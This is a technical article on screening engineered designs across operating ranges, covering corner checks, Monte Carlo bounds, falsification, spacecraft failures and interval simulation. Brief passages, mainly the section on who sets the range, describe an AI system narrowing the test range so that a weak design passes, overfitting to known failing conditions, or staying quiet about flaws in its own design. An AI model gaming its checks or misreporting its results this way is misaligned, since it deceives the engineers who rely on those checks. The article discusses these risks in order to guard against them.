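Another option is to narrow the range until a design passes, which is riskier. *SABLE* (2026) presents an AI system that sizes amplifier circuits and checks them in three corners. A full set would have had five, but the two most extreme were removed based on trial runs. One combined slow transistors with cold and low voltage, and the other combined fast transistors with heat and high voltage. *SABLE* calls the remaining three the "feasible" range, which suggests that designs did poorly in the other two. Dropping difficult corners is fine if the finished circuit will never operate in those conditions, but a device with a weak battery on a winter morning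 could come close to the cold, low-voltage one.

### Why conditions have to vary together

Bracket A failed only when its stiffness and the drum speed changed together. To find such failures, an engineer has to simulate combinations of parameters. If each of n parameters is set to one of two extremes, there are 2ⁿ combinations, called corners. Twenty parameters give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, which would take about 12 days to simulate at one second per run. Changing one parameter at a time would take only 40 runs but would miss these failures. Even in circuit design, which has far fewer corners, *AnalogScout* (Long, 2026) notes that simulating every candidate in every corner takes up most of the sizing time. The next section covers how to choose a manageable number of runs.

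Some combinations of extreme conditions can't occur. For example, if a washing machine always spins more slowly when the drum is full, nobody needs to simulate a full drum at top speed. But the engineer should make sure that a full drum still spins more slowly when the weight sensor fails.

Even checking every corner can miss the worst case, because it may lie inside the range. Suppose a bracket has a natural frequency of 20 cycles a second, and the drum can turn at 10 to 30 turns a second. With the same damping as before, the amplification is 1.3 at the slowest speed and 0.8 at the fastest, so the bracket passes at both ends. At 20 turns a second, the amplification is 25, five times the limit. Checking corners is enough if raising a parameter always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the other parameters. This condition fails for resonance and for any other effect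 that peaks inside the range.

In *Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties*, Feng, Zhang and Khandelwal (2025) optimised a simulated rubber-like block under compression several times. Some designs allowed for variation in the load, the material or the shape alone, and one allowed for all three at once, using 20 random variables. Each design that allowed for only one kind of variation deformed more than the combined design under the other two kinds.

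In the same study, the designs optimised for material variation were as sensitive as the ordinary design when stiffness varied symmetrically from left to right, but did much better when one side was softer than the other. An engineer who describes stiffness with a single number for the whole part, and varies only that number, would never simulate a part with one softer side.

### What a single load case hides

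In *topology optimisation*, a program distributes a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. The result can depend heavily on the exact load. Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, starts with a horizontal force of 10 units on a structure made of hinged bars. The best design is a single horizontal bar, which is very stiff along its length. But if the force tilts even slightly up or down, the bar swings on its hinge and offers no resistance. A real bar with welded ends would resist a little, though far less than it does lengthways.

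Making the bar five times as thick would not help the hinged version. This matters for loops like the one Berger and colleagues built, which design each part for a single load case. Solar structures optimised for a single day can have the same problem, as a later section describes.

Kočvara measures stiffness by *compliance*, the force multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves in the direction of the force. A stiffer structure has lower compliance. The *vulnerability* of a design is its highest compliance under any load in the range, divided by its highest compliance under the loads it was designed for. In the first example, the range includes forces with an added vertical component of up to 3 units, which tilts the force by up to about 17 degrees.

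To improve a design, Kočvara's method finds the most damaging load in the range, adds it to the list of loads, and optimises again with the same amount of material. It stops when no load in the range is more than 5% worse than those on the list. All four test problems needed two rounds.

| Problem | Vulnerability of first design | Compliance under original load, first design | Compliance under original load, final design | Highest compliance under listed loads, final design |
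|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | unlimited | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Long, slender frame | unlimited | 10.0 | 10.15 | 101.5 |
| Frame with three loads | unlimited | 4.82 | 6.30 | 6.61 |
| Flat plate | 35.93 | 48.88 | 56.54 | 111.8 |

Under the original load, the final, more robust designs are between 1.5% and 38% more flexible than the first ones. The plate is 16% more flexible, but its worst compliance falls from about 1,756 to about 116.

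The slender frame ends with a vulnerability of 1.00, so it counts as robust by Kočvara's definition, but its compliance is still ten times as high under a tilted load as under the original load. The definition only guarantees that no load in the range is much worse than the loads on the list. A range screen would also have to compare the compliance of 101.5 with a limit in the specification.

Kočvara's work began with a remark from an engineer whose company always tilts its loads by up to 30 degrees. The final design for the single-bar problem allows for tilts of only about 17 degrees, so that company would have to widen the range and run the method again.

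### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016 it opened its parachute as planned, began to swing, and crashed a few minutes later. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the inquiry report by ESA's inspector general, traces the crash to how the lander's software handled the swinging.

Schiaparelli's gyroscope could measure rotation only up to about 187.5 degrees a second. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the lander exceeded this limit about a second after the parachute command, and that the gyroscope stayed saturated for another second. The software assumed the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum rate while it was actually swinging back and forth, so the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees,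 nearly upside down. When the software combined this orientation with the radar readings, it calculated an altitude below ground. It released the parachute and, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) explains, ran the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 540 kilometres an hour.

The parachute opened at Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, but its pull changed rapidly in a way the simulations had not covered. A parachute's open area can pulse at supersonic speeds, and the inquiry concluded that this effect alone could explain the fast swinging. The simulator's parachute model left out the pulsing, so engineers could have simulated every allowed wind and speed without seeing it. A later section covers such errors in the physics model.

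Two other gaps were easier to close. Before the flight, the lander had swung at more than 150 degrees a second in some of the randomly varied simulations, but nobody then combined the worst values of the most important parameters to see how much faster it could swing. The engineers also believed that the gyroscope's saturation signal would last 15 milliseconds, and nobody tested this after delivery. Even at the maximum rate, the lander would have rotated less than 3 degrees in that time, and Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the signal had been that short.

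For the next mission, the inquiry recommended extra stress cases in which a simple oscillating force of varying size and direction pulls on the lander. Engineers can simulate this without a full theory of how parachutes pulse. This approach is useful whenever they know a disturbance exists but can't model it well.

### The first ispace lander

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander on 26 April 2023. The lander slowed to less than one metre a second, as planned, but its software estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface (ispace, *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements*, 2023). It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

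On the way to the landing site, the lander had crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped as the ground dropped away. To guard against a broken sensor, a software filter rejected any altitude reading too far from the software's estimate. The software therefore treated the correct reading as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

The simulated range therefore left out a sudden 3-kilometre change in ground height along the flight path. The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where the filter might have caused no trouble. SpaceNews reports that ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. The change came after the critical design review in February 2021. ispace ran many landing simulations, but by its own account they didn't adequately cover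 the terrain on the new route.

The filter was a precaution against one condition in the range, a broken sensor, but it made another condition dangerous. Anyone who changes where or how a machine will be used should revisit the operating range and run the screen again, even if the machine is the same.

### Who should set the range

If an AI system can change both the design and the operating range, it can get a passing result by narrowing the range. It could make a weak washing machine pass by limiting the laundry to two kilograms. Even an AI system with no tendency to cheat is a poor choice for setting the range alone, because it may well overlook the same conditions when listing what to test as it did when designing the machine.

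*SABLE* sensibly keeps the supply voltage out of the language model's control. The model can change 19 values in the circuit, such as transistor sizes and bias currents, but a separate, trusted part of the program sets the voltage for each corner.

People can still adjust the range even when the AI system can't, as the two missing corners show. It helps to fix the range before anyone sees how the designs perform. Later changes are sometimes necessary, but they should be based on how the machine will be used, such as the addition of a heater that keeps the circuit above freezing. If no design has passed yet, that is a reason to reconsider the project or the specification, but it doesn't change the conditions the machine will face.

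The people who set the range need to know how the machine will be used and what its parts do. For a garage door, these people include repair workers, who see what breaks, and the makers of the springs and sensors. On Schiaparelli, the main contractor wrote the mathematical model of the gyroscope, but the inquiry board thought the gyroscope's supplier should have written it. The board also suggested asking NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to review the parachute model for the next mission. The laboratory's simulations after the crash had shown many cases in which the gyroscope would saturate.

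An AI system can still help by suggesting conditions that people have missed. A reasonable rule is to let it propose additions to the range but not remove or narrow anything. A bad suggestion could then waste simulation time or lead to the rejection of a good design, but it couldn't make a bad design pass.

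## Sampling the range and searching it for failures

After fixing the operating range, people have to choose which conditions in it to simulate. Twenty parameters give more than a million combinations of minimum and maximum values, and the worst case may not be among them. Engineers can manage with fewer runs in two ways. They can simulate conditions drawn at random and use the results to put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of the range that could cause failures. Or they can have a program search for a failure, which often finds one sooner but provides no such limit if it finds none.

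### A Monte Carlo screen

*Monte Carlo simulation* means running a simulator many times with randomly drawn inputs. To screen pump bracket A this way, an engineer draws a stiffness between 80% and 120% of the nominal value and a drum speed between 90% and 110%, with every value equally likely. The simulator computes the amplification M for that pair, and the run counts as a failure if M is above 5. The engineer does this n times, counts the failures, and works out how large the failing share of the range could be. If the starting state also matters, the engineer can draw it along with the parameters. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) does this to estimate the risk that a system ends up in the wrong state.

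Suppose every run passes. Let p be the share of the range that causes failures. A random run avoids that share with a probability of 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The engineer looks for the p at which its probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/300, or 1%, of the range causes failures. If the true share were larger, 300 runs in a row would pass less than one time in twenty. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

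Bracket A fails over about 10% of its range, where the bracket is soft and the drum spins fast. In 59 random runs, the engineer would expect about six failures and would have only a 0.2% chance of seeing none. Varying one quantity at a time missed this region completely, but random sampling finds it even if the engineer doesn't know about resonance.

### The 59-run rule in nuclear safety

The same formula can give the number of runs. If the engineer wants to detect any failing share above 5% with 95% confidence, n has to satisfy

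0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

which means 59 runs. The number is well known in the nuclear industry, where it goes back to a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, recounts that Walter Shewhart, a founder of quality control in factories, wanted intervals that would cover a given share of a factory's products with a given confidence. Wilks proved that the extreme values of a random sample can serve as the ends of such an interval, whatever the shape of the distribution.

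Suppose an analyst simulates 59 accidents and notes the highest temperature reached in any of them. By definition, 5% of all possible accidents are hotter than the 95th percentile. The highest simulated temperature falls below that percentile only if none of the runs is among the hottest 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the highest simulated temperature is at least as high as the 95th percentile, and the plant passes if that simulated temperature is below the legal limit.

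The main application is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor's fuel heats up. In 1974, US regulators required deliberately pessimistic calculations for this accident because people did not yet understand it well. In 1989 they also allowed realistic simulations, if the results stayed within the limits with a "high level of probability". A guide from the same year put this level at 95% but barely dealt with the error from using a limited number of runs. The German company GRS later used Wilks's method to account for that error, and most of the industry followed. Earlier analysts had often fitted a fast stand-in model to the slow accident simulator and sampled that instead, but Wilks's method needed only 59 runs, so analysts could use the simulator itself.

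Analysts did not sample pipe break size at random. The US rule requires them to examine the whole plausible range of sizes, without assuming that some are more likely than others. A range screen can likewise step through the few conditions whose probabilities nobody can estimate, and sample the rest at random.

The 59-run limit is a rough estimate. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on cases with known answers. When the true 95th percentile was 1.645, the 59-run estimate was 2.313, about 41% too high. This errs on the safe side but could lead an engineer to reject a good design. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that a second set of runs can easily give a higher value than the first; by symmetry, the probability is one half. An analyst who disliked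 the first result could also repeat the runs and report the lower value, so it is sensible to settle the number of sets beforehand.

When a design has several limits, meeting each one separately does not guarantee meeting them jointly at the same level, as Mendizábal Sanz points out. A pump might stay cool enough in 95% of conditions and quiet enough in 95%, yet do both in only 90%. A simple solution is to count a run as a failure if it breaks any limit, so that 59 runs without a failure cover all the limits together.

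### When some runs fail

Strictly, one failure is enough for a range screen to reject a design. But engineers may still want to know how common the failures are, for instance to decide between a small repair and a new design. If k of n runs fail, the *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 it shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for a clean result. If bracket A fails in 6 of 59 runs, the observed share is 10% and the upper bound is about 19%.

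Hanson and Beard use this kind of calculation for NASA rockets in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*. A typical NASA requirement is that a rocket must stay within some limit in at least a stated percentage of cases, with a "consumer risk" of 10%. The consumer risk is the chance of accepting a rocket that fails more often than the requirement allows. Engineers choose a number of runs and a number of permitted failures that keep this risk at 10%, and they accept the rocket if it fails in no more runs than permitted.

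| Failure rate allowed | Runs | Failures permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 852 | 0 |
| 0.27% | 1,440 | 1 |
| 0.27% | 1,970 | 2 |
| 0.27% | 2,473 | 3 |
| 0.135% | 1,705 | 0 |
| 0.135% | 2,880 | 1 |
| 0.135% | 3,941 | 2 |
| 0.135% | 11,410 | 10 |

At a failure rate of 0.135%, 2,880 runs would produce about four failures on average, but the rule permits only one. In another of Hanson and Beard's examples, 5 of 2,000 runs fail, an observed rate of 0.25%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.463% at 90% confidence.

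A strict rule also rejects many good rockets. Suppose the limit is 0.27% and a rocket's true failure rate is 0.20%. With 2,000 runs and two permitted failures, the rocket would fail the check about 75% of the time. With 20,000 runs and 44 permitted failures, it would fail about 25% of the time, and with 200,000 runs it would almost never fail. Rejecting a good design matters little for a bracket that an AI system can redesign in half a minute, but for a rocket that took years to design, the extra simulations are well worth running.

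Hanson and Beard also limit random draws to the quantities that will still be unknown on the day of the flight. Other quantities differ between rockets but are known before launch, because engineers weigh the parts and test the engines. To cover these for Ares I, a rocket that NASA later cancelled, they set up a heavy, slow version and a light, fast version. The slow one had to lift its payload in the coldest month, and the fast one had to survive the stresses of a summer launch, when its solid fuel burns fastest.

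This matters because an average failure rate can hide a much higher rate among some rockets. Suppose one rocket in twenty is slow, and 2% of slow rockets fail while the others never do. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, which meets a limit of 0.135%, but the rate for slow rockets is about 15 times the limit.

### The error in basin stability

An estimate of basin stability, the share S of starting states that lead to the desired end state, has a sampling error too. For N random runs, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, give the standard error as

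√(S(1 − S)/N)

If S is 0.98 and N is 1,000, the standard error is 0.0044, so the true share is probably between 97% and 99%. When every run succeeds, the formula misleadingly gives an error of zero, even after only ten runs. The 3/n rule is a better guide in that case, although for ten runs it gives 30%, which only roughly approximates the exact bound of 26%.

The simulator's rounding errors can also affect the results, because a tiny error near a basin boundary can send a run to the wrong end state. Schultz and colleagues tested this with a driven pendulum that has fractal boundaries, simulating the same 1,000 starting states at several levels of numerical precision. Some starting states led to different end states at different precisions, but the estimated shares hardly changed. In a second system, with riddled basins, the estimates changed by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating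 the estimate at lower precision. If the two results differ by less than the standard error, rounding is not a serious problem.

### What the bounds depend on

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters, because each run counts only as a pass or a fail. So 59 clean runs give the same bound for a bracket with two varying quantities as for an engine with two hundred. This gives random sampling a great advantage over checking corners, which would take 2²⁰⁰ runs for the engine. Each run does take longer for a bigger system, and *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes that the time per run grows at least in proportion to the number of quantities in the state.

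However, a failure that needs many things to go wrong at once may take up very little of the range. If a machine fails only when ten independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their intervals, the failing share is one in ten billion. The speed at which the pump in the earlier example shakes itself apart takes up one millionth of the range, and an engineer needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. At one second each, those runs would take 35 days. A later section covers machines that have to fail even less often than this.

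The bounds also hold only for the distribution the engineer sampled. Suppose the engineer draws the bracket's stiffness and drum speed from bell curves centred on the nominal values, with the ends of the range three standard deviations away. The draws then bunch in the middle, and the share of runs that fail drops from 10% to under 1%, although the bracket is the same. At that rate, 59 runs find no failure about 60% of the time. If the bell curves describe real brackets and drums, the lower figure is a fair estimate of the failure rate. If they are only a guess, the engineer has mostly tested the conditions least likely to cause trouble. Sampling evenly is usually better for a range screen, because the aim is to find bad conditions anywhere in the range.

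*Latin hypercube sampling* spreads the draws more evenly. For 59 runs, the engineer divides the stiffness interval into 59 equal slices and takes one value from each, does the same for speed, and pairs the values at random. This samples every part of both intervals, which often makes averages more accurate. Because the pairing is random, though, the softest brackets might all end up with slow drums. The draws are also not independent, so the (1 − p)ⁿ formula doesn't strictly apply. An engineer who needs a guaranteed bound should use ordinary random draws.

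AI systems can produce many candidate designs, a problem NASA rarely has. A design that fails in 5% of conditions has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 runs. If an AI system submits 20 such designs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes relatively few extra runs, with 117 per design being enough for 20 such designs and 194 per design enough for a thousand.

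The engineer also has to draw new conditions for the final check, because the bound applies only to conditions that had no influence on the design. If the AI agents in a design loop like Berger and colleagues' see which of the 59 conditions a part failed in, they may end up with one that works in those 59 and in no others nearby.

### Searching for a failure

Random sampling chooses each set of conditions independently, so a near failure in one run does not make the next run any more likely to test similar conditions. *Falsification* uses near failures to choose which conditions to test next. The engineer writes the specification as a safety margin, a number that is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails, and an optimisation program searches for conditions that make the margin as low as possible.

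For bracket A, the margin (5 − M) is 2.23 in the nominal case, 0.62 with a fast drum and 0.08 with a soft bracket. In the fourth run, the program keeps the soft bracket, raises the speed by 1%, and gets a margin of about −0.3.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains the method with a simulated car that must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search program chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and the simulator fills in the values between them. The margin is 120 minus the car's top speed in those 20 seconds. With the first three throttle settings at full and the rest at zero, the car reaches 119.6, so the margin is 0.4. At full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and violates the specification by 0.2.

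If a specification has several limits that must all hold, its margin is usually the smallest of the individual margins. This can cause trouble when the units differ. If engine speed is in thousands of revolutions a minute and road speed is in the tens, the difference in scale can prevent the program from detecting progress on one of them. Margins can also be flat. A gearbox is either in third gear or not, so every nearby condition may give the same margin, leaving the program with no information about which way to search.

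The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification programs on shared test problems. Eight programs took part in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Each program had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table shows results on four requirements for the simulated car, in the version of the contest where the throttle and brake can change only at fixed times. Each figure is the average number of simulations per trial, counting only trials that found a failure.

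| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | none found | 472.6 (8 of 10 trials) | 30.7 | 1 |
| Low engine speed keeps early road speed below 35 | 156.6 | 108.2 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 20.5 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 47.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 161 |

ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the specification with numerical optimisation. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. CRLFal gets feedback during each run as well as at the end. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to suggest which conditions to try next. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and the results in the table support that decision. GLLMPro needed more simulations than random sampling did on the two gear requirements.

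In the first row, ten trials of 1,500 random runs produced no failure, so by the 3/n rule at most about 0.02% of random inputs break the speed limit. Random inputs keep changing the throttle and touching the brake, but a driver can break the limit just by holding the accelerator down for 20 seconds. If the operating range includes drivers who do this, the 0.02% bound does not show that failures will be rare.

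### Language models as searchers

GLLMPro found the speeding car on its first simulation in all ten trials. Its language model starts with information about what a throttle does. An ordinary optimiser has no information before its first result, so it could succeed on the first simulation only by luck.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. Their program LLM-Falsifier gives a language model the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of the last ten runs, including when the margin was smallest. With the names hidden and only the margins as feedback, the small model gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to find a case that broke the speed limit, and it failed in one trial out of ten. When it also had the names and the specification, it succeeded in every trial and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

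The main comparison used gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. The model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of them, although it had only 100 simulations per trial while its competitors had 1,500. It found a failure with the first simulation in every trial on six requirements, and never found one on four, two of which concerned gears, where the margin is flat. The models tested were small ones from 2025, so current models would probably do better. The method is slow, at about 82 seconds per simulation for the car, so it makes most sense when the simulator itself takes minutes or hours.

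Language models may be weakest at finding isolated faults. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) compared them with other search methods at optimising computer code and found that the language models covered the smallest part of the search space. They kept improving on their best result so far, which works if there are many good solutions but not if the best one is far from everything else. A pump that fails only within a tenth of a revolution per minute of one speed would be hard to find this way. A language model might guess that the pump has a resonance, but it would also have to guess the speed.

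### Methods for rare failures

Falsification stops at the first failure, without estimating how common failures are. Several other methods concentrate on dangerous conditions and still produce a probability.

*Importance sampling* draws suspicious conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for it. Each failing run counts with a weight,

w = (density of the real distribution) / (density of the distribution used)

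and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose the failing share is one in a million, and an engineer correctly suspects that it lies within a particular thousandth of the range. The engineer draws half of the runs from that thousandth and half from the whole range. Each run is now about 500 times as likely to hit the fault, so about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of a hit instead of three million. Each hit gets a weight of about 1/500. If the suspicion is wrong, half of the runs are wasted and the engineer needs six million. Worse, a few thousand runs would then almost certainly give an estimate of zero, with nothing in the results to show that the engineer looked in the wrong place.

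*Subset simulation* needs no such guess. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events:

1. Simulate 1,000 random conditions and keep the 100 with the smallest margins.
2. Make small random changes to those 100, accepting a change only if the margin stays at least as small as the largest among them, until there are 1,000 conditions again.
3. Keep the worst 100 of these and repeat until a tenth or more of the conditions are failures.

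Each round picks out roughly a tenth of the previous region, so six rounds reach a probability of (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 5,500 runs, because each round after the first reuses 100 earlier runs.

Subset simulation depends on the margin shrinking gradually as conditions approach the fault, as it usually does for a resonance. The filter fault on ispace's lander would have been much harder to find. Cliffs would have done no harm to the altitude estimate until they were just tall enough to trigger the filter, which ruined the landing. A margin based on the altitude error would therefore not have steered the search towards taller cliffs.

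*Adaptive stress testing* is for machines that face a series of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. A learning program plays the part of the environment and chooses a disturbance at every time step. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for unlikely disturbances. Among all the runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest

Σ ln(probability of the disturbance at step t)

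which is the most likely way for the machine to fail. This helps engineers decide what to repair first. Any drone will crash in a hurricane, but a crash caused by three ordinary gusts in a row is more worrying. Adaptive stress testing doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, since there may be many other paths to one.

### When a search finds nothing

One of the competition's test problems is a steam condenser that has to keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. No program found a failure in 2026, but the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list include a program called FReaK, which broke the same requirement in all ten trials, after 45.1 simulations on average. FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, fits a simpler model to the simulator and uses it to calculate where the margin should be smallest. An engineer who had only the 2026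 results for a new design might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The condenser's controller is a neural network, as are the controllers in many newer machines. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared two versions of each of eight control systems, one with a conventional controller and one with a trained neural network. The neural versions had on average 25.7% more core components and 20.5% more connections between them, and this added complexity gives a search more places where it can miss a failure.

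A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the share of conditions that fail, because its runs are not independent. The (1 − p)ⁿ formula assumes that each run has the same probability p of hitting a failure, regardless of earlier results. A search program uses earlier results to choose each new condition, so it may make 1,500 runs in one part of the range where the design never fails. Dividing 3 by 1,500 would give 0.2%, but that would not be a valid bound for the whole range.

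Some programs try both to find failures and to put an upper bound on the share of the range that fails. Part-X, which Khandait and colleagues also report on, divides the range into smaller and smaller pieces, fits a statistical model of the margin to each piece, and uses these models to estimate the share that fails. The results are not reliable yet. For the requirement that second gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds, random sampling needed about 74 runs to find a failure, which implies that a little over 1% of the range fails. Part-X found failures in all ten trials, yet its 95% upper bound on their share was zero, probably because the fitted models had smoothed over the failures.

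When people don't trust an AI system, they can rely more on its report of a failure than on its report that it found none. Anyone can check a reported failure by simulating that condition once. The competition's organisers do this for the failures that participants submit, and some have turned out not to be failures under the official rules. If the AI reports no failures, there is no condition to check, and it may have searched badly or kept quiet about a flaw in its own design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using language models as assistants to help generate test scenarios, with independent checks of their output wherever possible.

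It therefore makes sense to search first and sample afterwards. A search can reject bracket A after four runs, which avoids the need for a full sample. If several different search programs find no failures, the engineer draws a fresh random sample from the whole range and calculates the bound from that sample alone. If a design passes all 3,000 runs in such a sample, its failing share is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The searches don't lower that bound, but they make it less likely that any remaining failures have a cause as simple as hard driving.

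## Computing all outcomes of a range at once

Even if a large random sample contains no failures, the design could still fail in a small part of its operating range. Set-based simulation can cover the conditions that sampling misses, because it starts with a whole range of conditions instead of a single case and computes a range that must contain every possible outcome. Of the techniques engineers already use, this is the closest to the 2022 proposal for a physics simulator that takes ranges and returns ranges.

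### Interval arithmetic

The simplest approach is to replace every number in a calculation with an interval. The mathematician Ramon Moore developed this into a general method in the book *Interval Analysis* (1966). The rules for adding and subtracting are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To multiply two intervals, the program computes the four products of their ends and keeps the smallest and the largest. Division works the same way, as long as the divisor can't be zero. Because computers round their results, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

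For pump bracket A, r² is between 0.432 and 0.968 over the operating range, as in the earlier example. The table shows the interval rules applied to the rest of the formula for the amplification M.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| r² | 0.432 | 0.968 |
| (1 − r²)² | 0.00102 | 0.32262 |
| (2ζr)² = 0.0016 r² | 0.00069 | 0.00155 |
| Sum of the two terms | 0.00172 | 0.32417 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.0414 | 0.5694 |
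| M | 1.76 | 24.1 |

The upper end is higher than the true maximum of 19.7 because r² appears twice in the formula. The first term is smallest when r² is 0.968 and the second is smallest when r² is 0.432, so adding the two minimums treats r² as if it could have both values at once. This is called the *dependency problem*. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for AI systems with provable safety properties, gave a simpler example in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

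One remedy is to split the range, do the calculation for each piece and keep the most extreme results. With r² split into two equal pieces, the upper limit for M drops to 21.6. Ten pieces give 20.1 and a hundred give 19.75. This takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, because the number of pieces grows at least as fast as the number of corners.

Sometimes rewriting the formula works better than splitting the range. The sum under the root equals (r² − 0.9992)² + 0.00159936, where r² appears only once, so interval arithmetic on this version gives the exact maximum of 19.7.

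For bracket B, even the naive calculation gives an upper limit of 1.32, far below the permitted 5. So a few lines of arithmetic prove that B passes for every combination of stiffness and speed in the range, including those between the corners.

### Following a range through time

For a machine that changes over time, a set-based simulator has to carry a set of states from one step to the next. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the machine can get to from the given starting states and parameters. Programs can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an *enclosure*, a set that contains the reachable set and usually some states the machine can't reach.

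A box, with one interval for each quantity in the state, is the obvious shape for an enclosure, but it can keep growing even when the set of states inside it does not. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* illustrates this with a 2016 diagram of an idealised pendulum. On a graph of the pendulum's position against its speed, in suitable units, each run moves in a circle, so a square of starting states turns without changing size. After an eighth of a swing, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. The program then treats everything in that box as possible, including the empty corners, and puts a still larger box around it at the next step.

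After one full swing in eight steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. Shorter steps make an ordinary simulation more accurate, but they widen this box further, to about 480 times with 360 steps per swing. Friction doesn't necessarily prevent this widening, called the *wrapping effect*, since *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) shows that boxes can grow exponentially even when the exact set stays small. If friction shrinks the pendulum's motion by 10% at each of the eight steps, the true set shrinks towards a point while the box grows by 27% per step.

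A better shape is the *zonotope*, which has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₙ, its *generators*. It contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ, where each α is between −1 and 1

With two generators at right angles, this is a rectangle that can sit at any angle. In a linear system, the next state is a matrix A times the current state, plus the effect of any outside forces. One step then works as follows:

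1. Multiply the centre and every generator by A.
2. Add new generators for uncertain forces, such as wind.
3. Make a larger copy of the set that also covers the motion between the start and end of the step, and compare this copy with the specification.
4. If the list of generators has grown too long, replace the smallest ones with a box.

Suppose the pendulum's generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Two steps of an eighth of a swing turn them into (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0), which describe a square of the original size, whereas a box would have doubled in width. The fourth step brings back a little of the wrapping effect, but only for the smallest generators. If the system is nonlinear, the program uses a linear approximation at each step and adds a bound on the approximation's error. This error grows quickly with the size of the set, so wide ranges are much harder to handle than narrow ones.

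*Taylor models* use a polynomial plus an interval for the error. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through one step for a quantity x that grows at a rate of x². It starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25, and the step lasts 1/8 of a time unit. The program begins with a guess,

x(t) = z + z²t + e, with e between −0.125 and 0.125

The program tests the guess by putting it into the equation of motion, which means squaring it, integrating over time and adding z. This gives the same polynomial plus a remainder that interval arithmetic places between −0.047 and 0.082. The remainder fits inside the guessed error interval, so a theorem guarantees that the true solution stays within the guessed bounds for every z in the range. If the remainder had not fitted, the program could have tried a wider interval or a shorter step.

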